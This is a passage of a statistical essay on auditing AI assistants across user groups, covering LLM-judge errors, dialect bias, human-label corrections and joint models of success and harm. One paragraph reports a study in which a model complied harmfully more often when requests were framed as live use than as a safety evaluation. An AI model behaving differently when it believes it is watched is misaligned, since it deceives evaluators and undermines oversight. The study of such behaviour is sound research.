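Many audits use an LLM judge to label responses. Two rates describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how such errors distort a measured rate. For harm, their formula becomes

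measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

| Group (invented data) | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | True harm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most groups | 90% | 2% | 2% | 3.8% |
| A group whose dialect causes more false alarms | 90% | 5% | 2% | 6.7% |
| A group whose harms the judge often misses | 45% | 2% | 4% | 3.7% |

False alarms have a large effect because nearly all responses are harmless. In the dialect group, false alarms account for 73% of the responses the judge flags. The last group has twice the true harm rate of the others but appears slightly safer than most.

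Suppose an auditor pools these results using a prior with a mean of 3.8% and the weight of 200 cases. If the dialect group has 40 responses, its pooled rate will be about 4.3% on average. With 1,200 responses, it will be about 6.3%. When the group is small, pooling hides part of the false difference, just as it would hide part of a real one. More data moves the estimate closer to 6.7%, not to the true 2%, and narrows the interval around the wrong figure.

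### Evidence that judges' errors differ by group

The invented example assumes that dialect raises false alarms by 3 percentage points, which is plausible. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, prepared 20 messages with the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Of 19 models, 18 labeled the African American versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. Törnberg used few texts, and they were messages rather than chatbot responses. A similar effect could still occur in harm evaluations, because a harm judge often reads the user's message along with the response, and a chatbot may answer in the user's dialect.

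An auditor might try to correct the judge by telling it to rate as a member of the group would. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* on 23 open-weight models, using English texts that people of known gender, age, race and education had rated for offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Without demographic instructions, most models' ratings matched those of White raters better than those of Black or Asian raters.

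Telling instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) to answer as a Black rater made them match Black raters less well, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness. The match also worsened for Asian raters and women, but improved slightly for White raters and men. The models seem to have applied stereotypes. On a scale from 0 to 1, women rated offensiveness only 0.003 above the average for all raters, but telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. In an audit, such an instruction could create a subgroup difference that doesn't appear in the ratings of the group's real members.

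Judges can also misjudge harm depending on whom it concerns. Le Jeune and colleagues asked the 23 models in their study to rate the same 1,580 pairings of attributes that the human panel rated. On a five-point scale, the models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income, immigration status and several other attributes as less harmful than people did, by an average of 0.13 to 0.31 points depending on the attribute. They rated gender stereotypes as 0.12 points more harmful than people did. The pattern was similar across developers.

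These gaps are small, but they can matter when an audit counts everything above a cut-off as harmful. An audit using these models would tend to understate harmful stereotypes about older or religious people relative to those about gender. But the human panel is an imperfect standard, because all its members lived in the UK and about 90% were White.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a 2026 paper on multilingual evaluation, finds that judges agree fairly consistently across languages on whether a response is a refusal, but much less on whether it is safe.

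Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right about a particular group.

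### When one judge scores both success and harm

A joint model uses a group's success rate as evidence about its harm rate if the two are correlated across groups. If the same judge scores both, it can create a correlation between the measured rates even when the true rates are uncorrelated.

Suppose the true success rate is 78% in every group. The judge recognizes 95% of successes in most groups but only 85% in groups that write in the dialect, and it labels 10% of failures as successes everywhere. The measured success rate is then 76.3% in most groups and 68.5% in the dialect groups. The measured harm rate is also higher in the dialect groups, at 6.7% instead of 3.8%. With enough groups, a joint model would estimate a negative correlation between success and harm, and more responses would only make this false correlation look more certain. The model would raise the harm estimate for a small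 dialect group because of its low measured success rate, although the assistant serves all the groups equally well.

The same can happen within a group. If success and harm are unrelated, with true rates of 78% and 2%, the within-response correlation, r, is zero. But if the judge dislikes the style of 3% of responses and marks them all as both unsuccessful and harmful, r falls to −0.24.

Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. To avoid this, Rao and Callison-Burch asked about one criterion at a time in their main tests. Separate questions should help if the judge's verdict on harm influences its verdict on success, but not if the dialect lowers both verdicts independently. Using a different model for each label doesn't fully solve the problem either, because models often make the same mistakes.

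The false correlation could also be positive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of GPT models, cites research in which apologetic wording and other surface features changed judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. A judge that rates apologetic answers as safe but unhelpful would make success and harm appear to occur together.

These arguments describe how judges could err but don't establish how large the effect is in real audits. An auditor can check by having people label a random sample for both success and harm, then comparing the correlation between success and harm in their labels with the correlation in the judge's.

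### Does the sample represent the group?

Even with perfect labels, an evaluation can misstate a group's harm rate if its mix of questions differs from what the group asks. Suppose an assistant gives harmful responses to 6% of questions about medicines and 1% of other health questions, whoever asks. If medicines make up 20% of the test, the measured rate is 2%. If 60% of older users' questions are about medicines, their actual rate is 4%. Giving every group the same prompts would correctly show that the assistant treats identical questions alike, but it would miss that older users receive harmful responses at twice the measured rate. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that such design choices influence what can be concluded from an evaluation.

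Results from simulated users can also depend on how the test signals group membership. In Törnberg's study, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with White names in otherwise identical texts, by 3 percentage points on average. When the signal was dialect instead, the difference was 30 points in the opposite direction. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily see. A test that adds "I'm Black" to a prompt measures the effect of stating one's race, which may differ from how the assistant treats Black users who don't mention it.

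Auditors who infer users' demographics from names or writing style will also assign some people to the wrong group. If the true harm rate is 10% in one group and 2% elsewhere, but only 70% of the users assigned to that group belong to it, its measured rate will be 7.6%, and the groups will look more similar than they are.

### When is a comparison between groups valid?

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) questions whether a difference in performance between groups is evidence of unfairness. It studies predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of disease, and shows that even the best possible model generally performs differently across groups if the groups differ in their characteristics or in how often the outcome occurs. Equal performance is therefore an unreliable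 test of fairness when the data accurately reflect an unequal society.

They recommend adding a controlled comparison to the usual one. The auditor reweights the whole population so that it has the same mix of cases as the group:

adjusted difference = group's rate − population's rate after reweighting

For the older users, both rates are 4%, so the mix of questions explains the whole difference. What to adjust for depends on what the auditor believes caused the difference. When Pfohl and colleagues compared racial and ethnic groups in US census data, adjusting for people's other characteristics explained more of the differences in a model that predicted income than in one that predicted public health insurance.

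An adjusted difference of zero doesn't show that the assistant is fair. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not distinguish differences that even the best model would have from differences caused by poor fitting. If the assistant handles medicines badly because its developer neglected questions that mostly concern older people, reweighting would bring the adjusted difference to zero, but older users would still receive more harmful responses.

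The comparison can also fail when harm affects which conversations appear in the data. Suppose a group's true harm rate is 4%, but half of the users who receive a harmful response delete the conversation or decline to donate it. The remaining data would show a harm rate of about 2%, and reweighting by topic would not recover the missing conversations. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that when selection is biased, both the ordinary and the controlled comparison may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about how the selection works. Their analysis concerns predictors rather than chatbots, but this limit applies to any audit that relies on conversations that users donated or did not delete.

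### Correcting a judge with human labels

Judge error is easier to correct than selection, because people can label some of the same responses. If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, reversing the earlier formula gives the true harm rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

For the dialect group, the corrected harm rate is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 2%. But if the auditor uses the other groups' false alarm rate of 2%, the result is 5.3%. The dialect group's harm rate then appears to be 2.7 times that of the other groups, compared with 1.8 times before the correction.

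Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure when comparing two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at recognizing Gemma's wrong answers than Qwen's, so the shared correction made the error larger.

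The auditor can avoid this bias by estimating the error rates separately for each group, but that takes many human labels. Suppose people label 40 responses from the dialect group and about 39 are harmless. That leaves about one harmful response from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected harm rate would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, no matter how many other responses the judge labels. Using only the 40 human labels would give a standard error of 2.2 points.

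Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels more efficiently. Its simplest version adds the average disagreement in the labelled sample to the judge's overall rate:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

A refined version also estimates how much weight to give the judge. With enough labels, even a poor judge then does not make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Arawjo, whose evalstats package uses this version, gives a formula for how many human labels the result is worth:

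effective labels = human labels / (1 − c² × (1 − human labels / all responses))

Here c is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Suppose people label 40 of a group's 2,000 responses. If the judge's false alarm rate is 2%, c² is 0.42, and adding the judge's labels makes the estimate about as precise as one from 68 human labels alone. In the dialect group, c² is 0.23 and the equivalent is 51 labels. Arawjo recommends a c² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. A judge that meets this recommendation for most groups can therefore be barely usable for the group with the most false alarms.

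Arawjo recommends at least 30 randomly chosen human labels per condition, but this can be too few for rare harms. In the dialect group, the judge and the human raters have a 21% chance of agreeing on all 30. If they do, the correction would treat the judge as perfect and leave the measured rate at 6.7%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary disagreements, one in each direction, so that the interval reflects some uncertainty about the judge.

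### Can groups share a correction?

Averaging the corrections to a judge's scores across tasks or subgroups, to make up for having too few human labels in each, introduces bias whenever the judge's errors differ between them, as Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) show in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*. Their method instead uses the other tasks to estimate how the judge's scores relate to human ratings, then corrects the result with the task's own labels. They applied it to 72 comparisons of chatbot answers about the 2024 US election, with 40 human-labelled pairs in each, and got narrower intervals.

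But if the method also tunes the weight on the judge, they prove that learning from other tasks improves precision in large samples only when the relationship between scores and ratings is not a straight line. A judge that answers only yes or no has two possible scores, and a straight line can always connect two points, so an auditor who wants this gain needs a judge that returns a graded score or a probability. Tuning the weight on 20 to 40 labels also made the intervals too narrow in their tests, so they turned tuning off for the human data.

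Partial pooling of the judge's error rates has the same weakness as partial pooling of harm rates. Suppose the dialect group has 39 harmless responses and an estimated false alarm rate of 5%, and the auditor shrinks that rate toward 2% with a prior worth 200 harmless responses. The estimated false alarm rate would fall to 2.5%. The group's corrected harm rate would then be 4.8%, above the developer's 4% limit, although its true harm rate is 2%.

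Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, correct the predictions within each problem, then shrink the corrected estimates toward the original predictions by an amount that depends on how reliable the predictions are. In an audit, each group's corrected rate would shrink toward the judge's rate for that group. If the judge is accurate for most groups, the imprecise corrected rate of a small dialect group could move back toward the judge's biased rate of 6.7%. If a group has only 40 responses in total, as E does, it is simpler to have people label them all.

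All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but human labels can be biased too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 paper on automated moderation, describes a 2019 study in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they were told that its author probably wrote in African American English. Labels from annotators who weren't told this might have confirmed some of the judge's false alarms.

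## How can benefit and harm be modelled together?

When people label every response for both success and harm, an auditor can estimate a group's two rates together. The rates may be connected by two correlations. The within-response correlation, r, is between success and harm on the same response within a group, and the between-group correlation, ρ, is between the true success and harm rates across groups.

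### Why r and ρ can have opposite signs

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 health questions in each of three languages.

| Language (separate invented example) | Success rate | Harm rate | Harms among successes | Harms among failures | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 2% | 19 of 800 | 1 of 200 | +0.05 |
| Y | 70% | 4% | 36 of 700 | 4 of 300 | +0.09 |
| Z | 60% | 6% | 54 of 600 | 6 of 400 | +0.15 |

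Within each language, r is positive, as it would be if most failures were refusals, but ρ is negative across languages because the assistant is less helpful and makes dangerous mistakes more often in languages where it works less well. An analyst who combined all 3,000 responses would get an r of +0.09 and could miss that speakers of Z receive three times as many harmful answers as speakers of X.

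ρ can also be positive. If the assistant refuses one group's questions more often, that group gets fewer successes and fewer harms. Riley, Abrams and colleagues (2007), in *Bivariate random-effects meta-analysis and the estimation of between-study correlation*, describe a similar effect in medical tests. Studies use different thresholds for a positive result, so those that detect more of the sick people usually clear fewer of the healthy ones.

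r cannot be calculated from published rates alone. Group E had 28 successes and 3 harms in 40 responses, so r could be anywhere from −0.43 to +0.19, depending on how many of the three harms were in successful responses. Medical researchers have the same problem. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* notes that articles on clinical trials would not report the corresponding correlation.

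### Four outcomes for each response

The most direct model counts four outcomes: success with harm, success without harm, failure with harm, and failure without harm. If their probabilities in a group are π₁, π₂, π₃ and π₄, the four counts follow a multinomial distribution, the extension of the binomial to more than two outcomes. The other quantities follow from these probabilities:

success rate = π₁ + π₂

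harm rate = π₁ + π₃

r = (π₁ − success rate × harm rate) / √(success rate × failure rate × harm rate × harmless rate)

The simplest prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. It adds imaginary cases to each of the four counts. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses this prior to evaluate language models whose answers fall into several categories, and gives exact formulas for the average score under any weighting of the categories.

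The calculation for group E uses a prior worth 40 cases, with a success rate of 78%, a harm rate of 2.5% and no correlation between them.

| Outcome (group E, invented data) | Actual cases | Imaginary cases | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, no harm | 26 | 30.42 | 70.5% |
| Success, harm | 2 | 0.78 | 3.5% |
| Failure, no harm | 11 | 8.58 | 24.5% |
| Failure, harm | 1 | 0.22 | 1.5% |

E's pooled harm rate is 5.0%, the same as the beta-binomial model gave with an equally strong prior. With this prior, the number of successes does not affect the harm estimate. The Dirichlet distribution also fixes ρ, the correlation between groups' success and harm rates, at the r of the prior's average shares. In the three-language example, ρ would be +0.09, which has the wrong sign.

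A more flexible version works with log-odds. It compares each outcome with a reference outcome, here failure without harm, and gives every group its own deviation from the average:

log(π₁ / π₄) = average₁ + group deviation₁

and likewise for π₂ and π₃. Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein (2022), in *Bayesian multilevel multivariate logistic regression for superiority decision-making under observable treatment heterogeneity*, use a model of this type for clinical trials with several yes-or-no outcomes. They chose it partly because r can differ between kinds of patient, which some other joint models do not allow. Their deviations belong to clusters such as hospitals, and in their simulations, analyses that ignored the clusters produced too many false positives.

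Kavelaars and colleagues give each outcome's deviations a separate distribution. An auditor who wants to estimate ρ freely should let the three deviations correlate, but this requires estimating three spreads and three correlations, which is a lot to estimate from six groups.

### Success and harm rates that vary together

The bivariate normal model describes ρ directly. It extends the log-odds model for harm by adding a second log-odds for success:

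successes ~ Binomial(n, success rate)

harms ~ Binomial(n, harm rate)

(log-odds of success, log-odds of harm) ~ Normal with means μ_S and μ_H, spreads τ_S and τ_H, and correlation ρ

If we knew a group's true success rate, the model would predict its log-odds of harm as

μ_H + ρ × (τ_H / τ_S) × (log-odds of success − μ_S)

Suppose the average success rate is 78%, the average harm rate is 2.5%, τ_S is 0.25, τ_H is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5. For a group with a true success rate of 70%, the predicted harm rate rises from 2.5% to 3.75%. If ρ were zero, it would stay at 2.5%. How much this improves a harm estimate depends on how precisely the auditor knows the success rate and ρ.

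As written, the model assumes that r is zero, because it treats the counts of successes and harms as independent once the true rates are known. That is reasonable for E, where r is −0.02. But if r is far from zero, chance variation in the two counts will also be correlated within each small group, and the model's estimate of ρ could include some of this correlation. Riley and colleagues include r in a version that uses normal approximations, where it is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two rates.

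The assumption is correct when success and harm are measured on different prompts. Riley and colleagues make the same argument for medical tests, because researchers use ill patients to measure how often a test detects illness and healthy people to measure how often it clears them. The bivariate normal model needs only separate counts for each outcome, so it could estimate ρ from tests like Anthropic's for Fable 5.1, given counts for each of the 112 combinations of policy area and language. The multinomial model can't use such data because it needs both labels on each response.

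### Why ρ is hard to estimate

In the six invented groups, the raw success and harm rates have a correlation of −0.95. This is not an estimate of ρ, because the raw rates include sampling error and the two most extreme harm rates belong to the smallest groups. Removing the chance variation by the method of moments, as for the prior strength, gives a ρ of about −5, which is outside the possible range of −1 to 1. This happens because both rates vary only slightly more than chance would produce, which leaves very little true variation from which to estimate a correlation.

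A correlation cannot be below −1, so software that looks for the single best value will often stop there. Riley and colleagues got an estimate of −1 in both of their medical examples, which had 10 and 15 studies. In their simulations, estimates of −1 or +1 were common when there were few studies or a lot of sampling error. In one scenario with large sampling errors, 58% of the estimates were −1 or +1 even with 50 studies. A ρ of −1 would mean that a group's success rate exactly determines its harm rate, and the six groups contain no good evidence for that. If E had one fewer harm, the estimated spread of the harm rates would be zero and ρ would be undefined.

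Keeping the binomial distribution for the counts, instead of using a normal approximation, helps. Riley and colleagues simulated medical tests with a true ρ of −0.8. With 10 studies, the normal approximation estimated ρ as −1 in 54% of cases. The binomial model never gave an estimate of −1, but it failed to produce any estimate in about 40% of the simulations. With 50 studies, it nearly always produced one, and its 95% intervals for the average detection rate contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 81% for the normal approximation.

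Bayesian models give ρ a prior rather than relying on a single value. Many analysts treat all values from −1 to +1 as equally likely. Burke, Bujkiewicz and Riley (2016), in *Bayesian bivariate meta-analysis of correlated effects*, advise against doing this routinely, because such a prior can influence the results even though it looks neutral. They recommend basing the prior on what is already known, for example by allowing only positive or only negative values. They also found that a poor prior for the spreads can distort the posterior for ρ, especially when there are few studies.

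Even the sign of ρ can be hard to justify in an audit. Poor understanding of a group's language would make ρ negative, and frequent refusals would make it positive. An auditor who knows that the assistant rarely refuses anyone has a reason to favor negative values. Otherwise, it is safer to allow both signs, concentrate the prior around zero and repeat the analysis with other priors. *Multivariate meta-analysis* recommends testing several priors because results can differ markedly even among priors that appear vague.

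The multinomial model on the log-odds scale needs a prior for a table of spreads and correlations. Kavelaars and colleagues use an inverse-Wishart distribution, which makes the computation easier. The inverse-Wishart extends the inverse-gamma distribution, which Gelman criticized as a prior for a single spread, so the same caution applies.

### Groups that are unusual in only one respect

A subgroup can have a typical success rate but an unusual harm rate. The exchangeable-nonexchangeable model from the section on outliers can allow for this if it has separate categories for the two outcomes. Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng (2025) developed such a version for drug trials in *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials*. It allows each subgroup to be similar to the others in both benefit and toxicity, in benefit only, in toxicity only, or in neither. If a subgroup is similar in only one,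 the model sets the correlation between the two effects to zero, so an unusual result on one outcome doesn't affect the estimate for the other.

Cao and colleagues simulated trials with six subgroups of 12 to 24 patients. In one scenario, the drug's effect on toxicity was the same in every subgroup, but its benefit varied greatly. An ordinary bivariate model often made wrong recommendations for the two subgroups with the most extreme benefits, while the model with four categories kept its error rate low. Cao and colleagues measured benefit on a continuous scale, which carries more information per patient than a yes-or-no label, so an audit that records success as yes or no would yield less information from groups of this size.

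### Harm first, then success

A factored model divides the joint distribution into steps. It first estimates how often responses are harmful, and then how often harmful and harmless responses succeed:

success rate = harm rate × success rate among harmful responses + (1 − harm rate) × success rate among harmless responses

For E, the three raw rates are 3 in 40, 2 in 3 and 26 in 37. The auditor can pool each of them across groups with the same binomial models as before, and r can differ between groups. But success among harmful responses is hard to estimate when harm is rare. E has only three harmful responses and F has none, so F's estimate would come entirely from other groups. The auditor can avoid such small denominators by estimating success first, then harm among successes and among failures. For E, those rates would be 28 in 40, 2 in 28 and 1 in 12.

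If the auditor pools the three rates independently, the model in effect assumes that ρ is close to zero. In E, for example, harmful responses succeed 67% of the time and harmless ones 70%, so under this model raising the harm rate by five points would lower the success rate by less than 0.2 points. To learn about harm from success across groups, the auditor has to let the groups' deviations correlate, as in the multinomial model.

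| Model | Needs both labels on the same response? | Within-response correlation, r | Between-group correlation, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four outcomes, Dirichlet prior | Yes | Estimated for each group | Fixed by the prior |
| Four outcomes, correlated log-odds | Yes | Estimated for each group | Estimated indirectly |
| Bivariate normal | No | Assumed to be zero, or supplied by the auditor | Estimated directly |
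| Harm first, then success | Yes | Estimated for each group | Close to zero unless the groups' deviations can correlate |

### A blood pressure trial with eight subgroups

*Bayesian Bivariate Subgroup Analysis for Risk-Benefit Evaluation* (Henderson and Varadhan, 2018) applies a factored model to SPRINT, a trial with 9,361 participants at increased risk of heart disease. Half received standard treatment, which aimed for a systolic blood pressure below 140, and half received intensive treatment, which aimed for below 120. The treatment was meant to prevent "primary events", such as strokes, heart attacks and deaths from cardiovascular causes. The trial also recorded serious adverse events that the treatment might have caused, such as kidney injury and fainting.

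Intensive treatment reduced the number of people with primary events from 319 to 243 but raised the number with adverse events from 118 to 220. The joint counts show how these overlapped:

| Outcome | Standard treatment | Intensive treatment | Average change in three-year probability across subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | 4,264 (91.1%) | 4,245 (90.7%) | −0.019 |
| Adverse event only | 100 (2.1%) | 190 (4.1%) | +0.025 |
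| Primary event only | 301 (6.4%) | 213 (4.6%) | −0.007 |
| Both events | 18 (0.4%) | 30 (0.6%) | +0.001 |

Under both treatments, people with an adverse event were more likely to have a primary event. With intensive treatment, 13.6% of them did, compared with 4.8% of the others. If avoiding a primary event counts as the benefit, r is therefore negative, at about −0.08.

Henderson and Varadhan divided the participants into eight subgroups by age, sex and whether they had chronic kidney disease. The subgroups ranged from 441 to 3,528 people, but even the larger ones had very few people with both a primary event and an adverse event. Among the 1,706 women under 75 without kidney disease, 33 had an adverse event, and none of those 33 had a primary event. Estimated from this subgroup alone, the risk of a primary event would be zero for women with adverse events.

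The model first estimates the probability p of an adverse event in each subgroup under each treatment. It then estimates the yearly rate of primary events, λ₁ for people with an adverse event and λ₀ for people without one. The probabilities of avoiding a primary event up to time t are

with an adverse event: p × e^(−λ₁t)

without an adverse event: (1 − p) × e^(−λ₀t)

The model pools the rates of adverse events and primary events across subgroups on the log scale. It has no correlation parameter ρ between harm and benefit, so a high rate of adverse events in a subgroup does not change the estimated rate of primary events there.

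The main result is that, on average across subgroups, intensive treatment lowered the probability of avoiding both events by 1.9 percentage points (last column of the table), mostly because more people had an adverse event without a primary one. Henderson and Varadhan call the overall picture "somewhat ambiguous". The averages give the 441 women aged 75 or over with kidney disease as much weight as the 3,528 men under 75 without it. In the raw counts, the share of people with neither event fell by only 0.3 percentage points. A second version of the model, which built each subgroup's rates from separate effects of age, sex and kidney disease, also put the change in that share much closer to zero.

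Women under 75 without kidney disease differed most from the other subgroups. Intensive treatment had almost no effect on any of their four probabilities, and the 95% interval for the change in their probability of "adverse event only" excluded the average of +0.025.

Henderson and Varadhan combined benefit and harm in one measure by counting years without a primary event and giving less weight to the years of people who had an adverse event. They tried weights of 0.8 and 0.5. Under both, women under 75 appeared not to benefit from intensive treatment, with or without kidney disease, although the evidence was weaker for those with it. All four subgroups under 75 benefited less than average.

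The difference disappeared with another measure, which compares a random person on intensive treatment with a random person on standard treatment from the same subgroup. If only one of them has an adverse event, that person counts as better off only if they avoid a primary event for at least 20% longer than the other. On this measure, women under 75 without kidney disease were close to the average, and every subgroup's interval included the average. Whether a subgroup stands out can therefore depend on how the analyst combines the outcomes, even with the same data and model.

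An auditor could use the same structure to compare two versions of an assistant. The versions would correspond to the treatments, harmful responses to the adverse events, and failures to the primary events. Success is usually known as soon as a response is labelled, so a simple success rate could replace the yearly rates.

### AI evaluations that measure both outcomes

A short search of recent preprints found no AI evaluation that estimates success and harm jointly for each demographic group. One may exist, particularly in medical AI or tests of AI agents, which the search did not cover. Several evaluations use parts of the method.

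The closest study is *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026). It tested whether models behave differently when a request is described as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as neither. An LLM judge gave each response one of four labels, including refusal and harmful compliance. When requests were described as part of an evaluation, OLMo-3-Instruct refused 59% and complied harmfully with 3.6%. When they were described as live, it refused 55% and complied harmfully with 7.1%.

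Burnat and Davidson analysed refusal and harmful compliance in separate regressions. Each response could have only one label, which made the two outcomes negatively correlated (r ≈ −0.27 for OLMo-3-Instruct). A four-outcome multinomial model would account for this correlation. As a check, they also fitted a hierarchical model to each outcome, but grouped responses by the 20 test requests rather than by kind of user. One request produced 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful responses, so 20 requests would be far too few to estimate how refusal and harm vary together.

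Ali and colleagues come closer on demographics, having estimated how people's ratings of toxicity and helpfulness varied with country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. The odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women. But the study used a separate regression for each quality, and it grouped raters, not users. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a hierarchical regression for whether a model answers in the required format. A similar regression could be one step of a factored model, but format compliance is neither success nor harm.

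In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) combine several kinds of harm, including bias and unreliable information, into one risk score for each of 901 prompts. They do not measure benefit, and they warn that a low score may mean that a model refused or deflected the question.

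## How much does benefit data improve a harm estimate?

No joint AI evaluation exists yet, so the best evidence on the value of a joint model comes from the mathematics of the bivariate normal model and from medicine, where researchers have often compared joint and separate analyses. Both suggest that the gain is usually small. Success data make a group's harm estimate much more precise only if success and harm rates are strongly correlated across groups and the group's own harm data are weak.

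### The gain for a known correlation

Suppose an auditor knows the average success and harm rates, the spreads τ_S and τ_H, and the between-group correlation ρ. The auditor also knows that the within-response correlation r is zero. All quantities are in log-odds.

Before the auditor looks at a group's data, the variance of its true harm rate is τ_H². If the auditor then learned the group's true success rate, this variance would fall to τ_H² × (1 − ρ²), a standard result for two correlated normal variables. But the auditor only has a raw success rate, which includes sampling error. The reliability of that rate is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between groups:

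R = τ_S² / (τ_S² + s_S²)

The success data therefore reduce the variance of the harm rate to

τ_H² × (1 − ρ²R)

This becomes the prior variance for the group's harm data. In a normal model, precisions (one divided by the variance) add up:

1 / final variance = 1 / (τ_H² × (1 − ρ²R)) + 1 / s_H²

Let w be the weight that the group's own harm data would get in a separate analysis, τ_H² / (τ_H² + s_H²). Compared with that analysis, the joint model reduces the final variance by the fraction

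ρ²R × (1 − w) / (1 − ρ²Rw)

Benefit data can reduce the variance of a group's harm estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between harm and success rates across groups. The reduction reaches ρ² only if the auditor knows the group's success rate perfectly and has no harm data for the group. A correlation of −0.5 can thus reduce the variance by at most 25%. This would make the interval at most about 13% narrower, because its width is proportional to the standard deviation.

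### The estimate for group E

Group E had 28 successes and 3 harms in 40 responses, so s is 0.345 for success and 0.60 for harm. Suppose both spreads are 0.4 and the average rates are 78% for success and 2.5% for harm. The reliability of E's success rate is then 57%.

| Between-group correlation, ρ (invented data) | Harm rate predicted from E's success data | Weight on E's own harm data | E's estimated harm rate | 95% interval | Reduction in standard deviation |
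|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate analysis) | 2.5% | 31% | 3.5% | 1.9% to 6.6% | none |
| −0.5 | 2.8% | 28% | 3.7% | 2.0% to 6.6% | 5% |
| −0.8 | 3.0% | 22% | 3.7% | 2.2% to 6.2% | 16% |
| +0.5 | 2.2% | 28% | 3.1% | 1.7% to 5.6% | 5% |

At a ρ of −0.5, the success data raise E's estimate from 3.5% to 3.7% and hardly change the interval. They add about as much information as harm labels for another 15 responses with E's raw harm rate. At −0.8, they add as much as labels for about 52 such responses, but the estimate is still 3.7%. The stronger correlation raises the harm rate predicted from E's low success rate, but it also reduces the weight on E's high raw harm rate, and the two effects cancel out.

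These changes are small compared with the effect of the prior for harm. The two beta priors gave estimates of 3.3% and 5.0% from the same three harms. Even raising τ_H from 0.4 to 0.5 in a separate analysis moves E's estimate to 3.9%, a larger change than the success data produce.

The last row shows a risk of the joint model. The gain in precision depends on ρ², so ρ = +0.5 and ρ = −0.5 give the same gain, but they move the estimate in opposite directions. An auditor who gets the sign of ρ wrong will move E's estimate the wrong way and report more confidence in it.

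### Medium-sized groups can gain the most

One might expect the smallest groups to benefit most from success data, because their harm estimates are the least certain. But their success rates are uncertain too. With the same assumptions as before, group D gains the most:

| Group (invented data) | Cases | Reliability of success rate, R | Weight on own harm data, w | Reduction in standard deviation, ρ = −0.5 | Reduction in standard deviation, ρ = −0.8 |
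|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 97% | 79% | 3% | 14% |
| B | 600 | 94% | 70% | 4% | 17% |
| C | 300 | 90% | 58% | 6% | 20% |
| D | 150 | 80% | 32% | 8% | 24% |
| E | 40 | 57% | 31% | 5% | 16% |
| F | 25 | 39% | 0% | 5% | 13% |

D and E both had three harms, so their harm data are about equally weak, but D's 150 responses give a much better estimate of success. (F's weight is zero because the normal approximation ignores a count of zero harms. With a binomial model, the weight would be slightly higher and the gain slightly smaller.)

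Franco and Bell (2019), in *Using American Community Survey Data to Improve Estimates from Smaller Surveys*, reach the same general result for US government surveys. They estimate quantities such as the share of people without health insurance in each state by modeling a small survey jointly with the much larger American Community Survey. Their problem is closer to an audit than most medical research is, because they want a good estimate for every state, not just the national average. They show that the gain depends on ρ and on the ratio of sampling variance to between-area variance in each survey. In their applications, the joint model substantially reduced the variance of the estimates. However, a much smaller survey is unlikely to improve a large survey's estimates by much.

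In an audit, the success data serve as the larger survey, even though both labels come from the same responses. Successes and failures are both common, while harms are rare, so the sampling variance of E's log-odds is three times as large for harm as for success. At a ρ of −0.5, E's success data therefore reduce the standard deviation of its harm estimate by 5%, while its harm data reduce the standard deviation of its success estimate by less than 2%.

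Franco and Bell's two surveys measured the same or nearly the same thing, which makes a high correlation likely. Few audits have this advantage. Franco and Bell also warn against using the second survey's raw estimates as an ordinary predictor, which ignores their sampling error. If an auditor treated E's raw success rate as exact, with ρ at −0.8, the standard deviation would seem to fall by 33% instead of 16%.

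The formulas assume normal errors, which is a rough approximation for a count of three harms. In other work on local poverty rates, Franco and Bell found that similar calculations for normal models generally agreed with the variance reductions from their binomial models.

### When success data add nothing

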